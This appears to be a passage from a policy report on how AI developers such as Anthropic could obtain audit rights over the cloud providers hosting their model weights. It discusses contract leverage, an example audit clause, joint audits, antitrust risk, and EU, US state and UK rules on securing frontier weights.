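Chips are scarce, so a provider can often sell the same capacity to a customer who asks for fewer rights. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company "scrambled" for capacity because demand had surprised it. A developer that short of capacity is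 unlikely to reject a contract over its audit clause.

Waiting for better terms is expensive. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, so a shortage of computing could quickly reduce its revenue.

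The hyperscalers supply Anthropic and also compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that the hyperscalers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into its business. This competition strengthens the case for an audit but also makes one harder to obtain, because a hyperscaler may suspect that the auditors will learn about its chips and models.

Some suppliers also control money that Anthropic may want. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. An audit dispute that delayed new capacity at Amazon could also delay the next $5 billion.

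That pressure has probably eased. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it depends less on its suppliers' financing. Its "strategic business partners" mainly hold shares that normally carry no votes, so they can't use those shares to change how it negotiates.

SpaceXAI is the supplier that Anthropic could most easily leave, but SpaceXAI could respond to an unwelcome audit request by giving 90 days' notice itself. Anthropic would then have three months to replace capacity that costs about $3.1 billion a month when fully delivered, and SpaceX would lose a customer worth more than half its revenue. Since both sides would lose a lot, a modest audit clause seems achievable here.

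### Why timing matters

A provider is most likely to accept an audit clause while it is competing for the order. Once the customer signs, the minimum payments are guaranteed, and the provider has little reason to take on a new duty unless it gets something in return. Anthropic has already signed with all three hyperscalers, so if it didn't ask for audit rights before signing, it missed its best chance to get them.

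Anthropic will have other chances to bargain, though, because large computing contracts change often. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion in the first amendment, and Anthropic could have asked for better security terms in return. The SpaceXAI agreements become cancellable early next year. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late, according to Sean. If any of that capacity is meant for Anthropic, Anthropic could offer not to cancel a delayed block in exchange for an audit clause.

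An audit clause also needs to give the customer a remedy for the problems an audit finds. Suppose Anthropic's auditors found that hundreds of a provider's employees had access they didn't need to the machines that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic could end the contract only if this was a serious breach that the provider failed to fix. The provider would probably argue that it wasn't a serious breach, since nobody had stolen anything and the service had never stopped. Anthropic could move the weights elsewhere, but it would still owe the contract's minimum payment for capacity it no longer trusted.

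DORA gives banks a right to end a cloud contract over such a weakness, but an AI developer has to negotiate for that right. It also has to negotiate for relief from its minimum payments if it moves its model weights.

### What OpenAI's agreements suggest

OpenAI has signed contracts worth more than Anthropic's, but less is known about their terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, with capped contracts included at their maximum value. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the public documents covering $688 billion of its contracts leave open whether it can cancel them.

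About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle, and no other AI developer in AIStockWire's count has a contract there. Such a customer would be very hard to replace, so OpenAI probably has more influence over Oracle than Anthropic has over any hyperscaler. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft dates from its corporate restructuring in October 2025. Audit terms would have been a small item in a negotiation about who owned and controlled OpenAI.

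CoreWeave's published contracts are the best evidence that AI developers can bargain over security. OpenAI got a right to test security and Meta got a sanction for withholding information, so each company probably negotiated at least some of its terms. A future customer could ask for both terms.

### Leasing the building instead

An AI developer that leases a whole data center may be able to decide who enters it, which would reduce its need for audit rights. Anthropic is pursuing a version of this with a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. The first facility opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic expects the plan to account for a growing share of its computing investment.

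Anthropic has announced $50 billion of custom-built data centers with the infrastructure company Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Macquarie Asset Management (2026) has announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture with GIC and Anthropic that will develop and operate purpose-built data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

Amazon's objection that visits expose other customers doesn't apply to a building with one tenant. The tenant could negotiate to place its own guards at the door and have the camera footage sent to its own staff. Before construction starts, it could also specify limits on data flow.

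But under Anthropic Direct, outside technicians will still work near the machines, because Anthropic's partners will manage the data centers. A young partner may have less experience than Amazon in vetting staff. Anthropic therefore still needs a right to audit these partners. It should also check what rights it has given to others, since a company that owns the leased chips may want to inspect the chips.

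Leased buildings won't replace the hyperscalers soon. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon lasts until 2036, and it can't sell Claude through the hyperscalers' own services without putting weights on their machines. But it could keep its unreleased models in dedicated buildings, and it would have a better alternative to fall back on in its next negotiation with a cloud provider.

### Could AI developers audit together?

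Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing capacity from Amazon and Microsoft, and together they have committed $248 billion to Amazon, according to AIStockWire. Both have an interest in knowing who can log in to the virtualization layer and who repairs the servers. They could find out through a joint audit at lower cost than through separate audits. European banks already audit cloud providers jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

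The banks use their own employees as auditors. This would work badly for AI developers, because an OpenAI employee who inspected Anthropic's machines could learn how many chips Anthropic has and how it connects them. An independent firm should do the work instead. It could give both developers its findings about shared systems, but report on each developer's own machines only to that developer. Google and Microsoft would be awkward members of the group, because they train AI models but also compete with Amazon to rent out machines.

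Competition law restricts what such a group can do, because its members are rivals. A common list of security tests is probably low-risk, since it doesn't fix prices or limit anyone's output. The members would take a much bigger risk if they shared their prices or expansion plans, or agreed to stop buying from a provider that failed the audit. Competition authorities would pay particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about 89% of the contract value that AIStockWire counts. Each company should decide separately how to respond to the audit's findings.

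A lawsuit filed in September 2026 may make AI developers' lawyers more cautious. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

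Altman's view seems right for a joint audit, which wouldn't slow anyone's development. But companies can spend a lot defending even a weak lawsuit. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on this. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance confirming that AI developers may audit a shared supplier together would probably be enough.

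### An example clause

An AI developer could propose the following terms to a hyperscaler. The time limits are illustrative.

1. **Auditor.** The developer appoints an independent firm. The provider may reject the firm only if it is unqualified or works for a competitor.
2. **Systems.** The auditor may examine anything through which a person could read, copy or move the model weights. This includes the virtualization layer, administrator accounts, encryption keys, repair records and subcontractors' sites. The auditor chooses the samples.
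3. **Frequency.** The auditor carries out one full audit a year, with 15 working days' notice, and may make two site visits a year without notice.
4. **Extra audits.** The developer may demand an audit within 72 hours if an intruder enters a relevant building or system, if a machine fails remote attestation and the provider can't explain why, or if a new subcontractor gains access to the machines.
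5. **Other customers.** The provider's staff run the searches while the auditor watches, and they hide other customers' details. If a test could harm another customer, the provider must offer a substitute that the auditor accepts as equally informative.
6. **Failed findings.** A finding is critical if one person acting alone could copy the weights without detection. The provider must block that route within 48 hours and repair the underlying weakness within 60 days. Until the auditor confirms the repair, the developer may withdraw its weights from the affected machines, and its minimum payment falls in proportion.
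7. **Termination.** If the provider refuses an audit, or hasn't repaired a critical weakness after 90 days, it has committed a serious breach and the developer may end the contract.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI may leave a gap when an intruder apparently reaches no data. Extra audits after an intrusion would close that gap. The termination rule would prevent a long argument about whether a security weakness is serious enough to justify ending the contract.

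Suppose the auditor finds that a technician working alone could attach a device to a server and copy the weights. The affected region supplies a tenth of the capacity under a contract the size of Anthropic's with Microsoft. The provider immediately sends a second person to every repair, but takes 60 days to install tamper-resistant cameras. If the developer withdraws its weights for those 60 days, the minimum it must pay the provider falls by about $110 million. That loss would matter even to a hyperscaler, and the developer wouldn't have to threaten to move its whole business.

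The provider could reasonably object that an AI developer whose sales had fallen might want the provider to fail an audit, because the developer could then stop paying for machines it no longer needed. It seems fair for the provider to ask for a neutral technical expert to settle disputed findings within a week, and for a limit on how far the minimum can fall in any one year.

If the provider still resisted, the AI developer could give up one of the unannounced visits or accept a full audit every two years. It should insist on the auditor's right to choose the samples, because otherwise the provider could steer the audit away from its weakest controls. It should also insist on the reduction in the minimum payment, so that the provider would lose income if the auditor found a problem.

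## Should the law give AI developers or their regulators these rights?

The main AI laws in the EU and the US make AI developers responsible for protecting their model weights but give neither the developers nor their regulators a right to inspect the cloud providers that store the weights. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring audit clauses in hosting contracts, by overseeing the hosts directly, or by attaching conditions to government purchases. The best reason to do so is that a theft could harm people who have no say in the contract. The biggest obstacle is that AI developers don't yet have an experienced supervisor to enforce such a rule.

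### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the AI developer (which the Act calls the model's "provider") to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start imposing fines a year later.

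"Physical infrastructure" in Article 55 presumably includes a rented data center, because the article makes no exception for buildings that the developer doesn't own. An AI developer would then be responsible for guards and technicians it doesn't employ. Banks are in the same position under DORA, but DORA lists the clauses that a bank's contract must contain, and Article 55 has no such list. A developer can tell a hyperscaler that it needs an audit right to meet its legal duty, but if the hyperscaler refuses, the article doesn't stop them from signing a contract without one.

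Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is voluntary. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it calls for protection against theft and unauthorized access throughout a model's life and covers physical security and insider risks. These commitments fit the problem of rented machines well, but they bind only the companies that sign the code. Signing as the developer of its own models doesn't commit a hyperscaler to anything for the models it hosts for others.

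### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" probably means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model sold as an online service.

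The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same requirement from 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it places its duties on whoever trains the model, so a company that only stores the weights has none. One more loosely worded clause penalizes "any person" who operates a large frontier model partly in New York without a current disclosure on file, which arguably includes a hyperscaler that runs Claude on its own service. But the duty to file belongs to large frontier developers, and the disclosure contains ownership and contact details, not security evidence.

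Both laws also have a gap in their reporting rules. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe that the law covers separately. An AI developer that found a complete copy of its best model on a stranger's server might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, and by then nobody could retrieve the copy.

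The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition but adds an audit requirement that the other two lack. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the framework rules. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

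The Illinois Act doesn't give the auditor a right to enter a cloud provider's premises, so an AI developer can hand over only the evidence it has. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that two people must approve any access to weights on a partner's machines. The auditor will want to see a sample of approvals. If the developer can't obtain them from the partner, the auditor has to rely on the partner's SOC 2 report or record that the evidence was missing. The auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy, so the gap might become public. A developer that wanted to avoid that would have a new reason to negotiate an audit right.

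A developer could also avoid the problem by promising less about cloud providers in its framework, since the three states let developers write their own.

| Law | In force | What it requires for model weights | How it might reach the host indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Adequate security for the model and its infrastructure | The developer is responsible for rented buildings too |
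| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Protection against theft throughout the model's life | Commitments on physical security and insiders |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published security practices, which the developer must follow | Whatever the developer promises about its hosts |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | The same, and possibly future rules |
| Illinois Act | January 2028 for the framework and audit | The same, with a yearly independent audit | The auditor may ask for evidence from the host |

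### How far a bank's rights reach

DORA can give an inspector access to a building that holds model weights if a bank uses the model for a critical or important function. The AI developer is then one of the bank's technology suppliers, and its cloud provider is a subcontractor that must grant the bank the same access and audit rights as the developer does.

Suppose a German bank uses an AI model to block fraudulent payments, and the developer runs the model for the bank on rented machines in Frankfurt. The bank's auditor may visit the data center and test who can log in to those machines. The machines hold a copy of the model's weights, so the test also shows who might be able to steal them. The auditor can't run this test for most of the other copies.

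| Where a copy of the weights sits | Can the bank have it inspected? |
|---|---|
| The Frankfurt machines that serve the bank | Yes |
| Backup machines that would take over from them | Yes |
| Machines in Virginia that serve only other customers | No, except for systems they share with Frankfurt |
| The cluster where the developer trains its next model | No |

The bank's audit right is limited because DORA is meant to protect the bank's service and data, and a thief could copy the model's weights without interrupting the service or reading any payments. The bank has more reason to worry about tampering, since someone who could alter the weights might make the model ignore certain frauds. Its auditor could therefore justify checking who can change the weights, and many of the same people can probably copy them. But the findings belong to the bank, and the developer might need permission from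 both the bank and the hyperscaler to see them.

If the bank instead buys the model through a hyperscaler's own service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the hyperscaler is the bank's direct supplier and grants access to its own machines. The AI developer doesn't have to obtain anything for the bank, so it loses a useful argument for including inspection rights in its own contract with the hyperscaler.

### The Treasury Committee's recommendation

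In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee proposed using the UK's critical third parties regime for AI as well as for cloud services. It concluded that the Treasury and the financial regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI, and that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee considered UK financial firms "overly reliant" on a few US technology companies (Mortgage Solutions, *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks*, 2026). It also noted that the Treasury had not designated any providers, although the regime had existed for more than a year (Lewis Silkin, *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services*, 2026).

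The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence for possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July it designated the four largest cloud providers to UK finance. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, belong to groups that also train AI models, but none of the four is a specialist AI developer like Anthropic or OpenAI.

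Designating an AI developer might, as a side effect, help protect its model weights. A designated company must check the suppliers on which its most important financial services depend, and an AI developer's main supplier is usually its cloud provider. The developer could then tell the cloud provider that UK regulators expected such checks. It still couldn't compel the provider to give it access, and the regulators would care most about whether the service kept running for banks.

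### Required contract clauses

Lawmakers could copy Article 30 of DORA and forbid large AI developers to store frontier weights with a cloud provider unless the contract includes an audit right, prompt notice of intrusions, and a remedy if the provider doesn't repair a serious weakness. As under DORA, the law would bind the customer, not the provider.

Regulators could use a New York bill for this if it passes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced by Senator Gounardes in May and sent to committee, would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The bill doesn't mention cloud providers, but the state could set a minimum standard for what hosting contracts must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the general approach in *Why SB 53 Would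 Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards for AI companies. Applying its argument to hosting contracts is an inference.

In New York, the state attorney general and the Department of Financial Services office that oversees the RAISE Act would handle enforcement. In the EU, the Commission could perhaps get a similar result without a new law by explaining what "adequate" protection means for rented machines.

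AI developers would pay most of the cost. At the rates Microsoft charges banks, a large audit of one cloud provider might cost $2 million in provider fees. A developer that audited five providers every year would therefore pay about $10 million a year in fees, and would also have to pay its own auditors. The government would need only a small staff to read contracts and audit reports.

New York's current penalties are low by comparison, capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped all five audits would save money if a court treated them as a single violation. If the court counted each missed audit separately, the maximum penalty would be $13 million, more than the audit fees the developer avoided.

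Clauses required in hosting contracts would not cover Google's own models, because Google trains Gemini in its own data centers and has no hosting contract with itself. Anthropic would bear a burden that one of its main competitors avoided. To prevent this, the law would also have to require an independent audit of weights that a company hosts itself, as Illinois in effect does. The clauses would apply normally when Google hosts Claude, though Google could reasonably insist on an auditor who doesn't work for Anthropic.

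### Direct oversight of the hosts

A regulator could instead examine every company that stores frontier weights, whether or not the company has bank customers. The regulator could enter data centers, demand access records and, following the UK's approach, order repairs. These powers would cover the training clusters and unreleased models that a bank's audit misses.

The EU could widen the Lead Overseers' mandate or lend their examiners to the Commission. The UK Parliament would have to add a new ground for designation, because the current one concerns financial stability. The US most needs such a regulator, because so many of the machines and engineers are there, but creating one would be hard. A federal regulator would need an act of Congress. States could act on their own, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration strongly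 opposes any state laws that regulate AI developers.

The main expense would be specialist staff. As an illustration, 40 examiners at $300,000 a year each would cost $12 million a year, which ten hosts could cover by paying $1.2 million each. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the price of a data center. The EU already charges cloud providers for the oversight they receive from financial regulators, and New York and Illinois charge AI developers for the cost of administering their AI laws.

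Direct oversight treats Google more consistently than the other designs do. Examiners would apply the same tests to Google's machines whether those machines held Gemini or Claude, and Anthropic wouldn't have to negotiate with a competitor. But the regulator would learn both companies' secrets and would need strict rules about who could see what.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which hosts to cover. A threshold of 10^26 training operations may miss an excellent model that was trained more efficiently. California addresses part of this problem by having its Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year. A company that rents out whole servers may also not know what its customers keep on them, so the regulator would need developers to report where their weights are, and that list would be valuable to a thief.

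### Conditions on government purchases

Governments could refuse to buy a model unless an independent auditor had examined the places where its weights are stored. This would need no new regulator, because the purchasing agency could enforce the requirement by withholding or ending a contract. The developer and its hosts would pay for the audits and probably recover some of the money through higher prices.

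The condition should cover every copy of the weights, since agencies often use a separate, better protected part of the cloud. An auditor who checked only that part would miss the ordinary data centers, where a thief could steal an identical copy. Google sells both models and cloud services, so a government could apply the condition to any model Google hosts, including Gemini, even though Google has no contract with itself.

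Purchasing conditions are weak when the buyer is unwilling to go without the product. FedRAMP backed down in 2024, when agencies already depended on the Microsoft service it was reviewing. A developer with few government customers could also ignore such conditions.

| | Required clauses | Direct oversight | Purchasing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The AI developer's regulator | A regulator of hosts | Government buyers |
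| Who pays | AI developers | Hosts or AI developers, through fees | Sellers, and partly the government |
| Weights that Google hosts for itself | Missed, unless the law adds an audit | Covered | Covered if Google sells the model to the government |
| Weights that Google hosts for Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered if Anthropic sells the model to the government |
| Main weakness | Depends on a young supervisor | Needs new powers and scarce experts | Ends where the government's buying power ends |

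Required clauses are probably the most practical of the three to start with, because they can build on existing laws. Direct oversight would do more for security, but it would take longer to set up and would add little if its examiners lacked the skills to test a hyperscaler's systems.

### The case for a law

The state legislatures have already accepted that stolen weights could hurt outsiders. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers the "storage" of a frontier model as well as its use, and it includes incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through expert help with a biological weapon. A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and banks are among the potential victims. A top New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model can be a reason to update their cyber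 risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

Companies have too little reason to spend money preventing harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. Suppose a thorough audit program costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 0.8%. If a theft would cost the AI developer $5 billion, the program saves it an average of $10 million a year, so the developer won't buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $10 billion, the total saving is $30 million a year, and society would want the program. The argument for a law depends on how much the developer itself would lose, because with these invented figures, a developer that stood to lose more than $10 billion would pay for the audits anyway.

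The externality argument is therefore weaker for the largest developers, which have a lot to lose, than for a smaller one that hosts a dangerous model cheaply. Either way, the cloud provider has worse incentives than the developer, because its standard terms limit its liability to a customer to at most a year's fees and give people harmed by a stolen model no claim under the contract.

The other main argument is concentration. The Treasury Committee made this argument about banks, and extending it to model weights is an inference. Several AI developers rent from the same few hyperscalers, so one flaw in a shared system could expose more than one company's weights. A regulator could see all of this risk, while each developer would see only its own part. The argument is less convincing for developers that rent whole servers or build dedicated data centers.

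### The case against

DORA helps thousands of financial firms, many of them far too small to negotiate with Amazon. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the largest sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. These customers may not need a law to get an audit clause, but they might trade the clause away for faster delivery of chips, and outsiders would bear some of the risk. This supports a short list of clauses that a developer may not give up, but not a copy of the whole banking regime.

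Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A bank needs a license, and its supervisor has usually watched it for years. AI developers have no comparable license or supervisor. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). But registration isn't a license, and a developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

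The office has an advantage over a completely new agency because its parent department already knows how to supervise companies that depend on suppliers. The department has regulated financial firms' cybersecurity for almost a decade, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, and may want a similar role in AI. The office can also require extra reports from developers if the reports would help with safety and transparency, so it could probably ask them today what they are allowed to inspect at their hosts.

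Duplicate oversight is also a reasonable worry. A large cloud provider already deals with SOC 2 auditors, groups of banks and financial regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. Levi and colleagues describe the state AI laws as an "emerging patchwork". According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard. This suggests that OpenAI minds strict rules less than inconsistent ones. Illinois will let developers follow a federal regime instead of its own if the federal audits and incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent.

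*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could also use the platform to share audit findings about hosts, so that a provider wouldn't have to answer the same questions in every state.

But wider sharing would increase the risk of leaks. Illinois deals with this by letting developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, without copying it or taking notes. It also exempts unredacted reports from freedom of information requests. These limits seem sensible for details of an unfixed weakness, but if developers use them for everything, auditors will struggle to support any criticism.

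Finally, a detailed law might require outdated security measures. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is a better starting point for AI than prescriptive rules, because the technology changes faster than such rules can keep up. For example, developers might neglect remote attestation if the law required yearly visits, or physical security if it required attestation. A rule could avoid naming any technique by requiring the developer to show, for each place that holds its weights, who could copy them and how it knows. The developer could show this with attestation reports, access logs or an inspection, but it could not use a host that allowed none of these.
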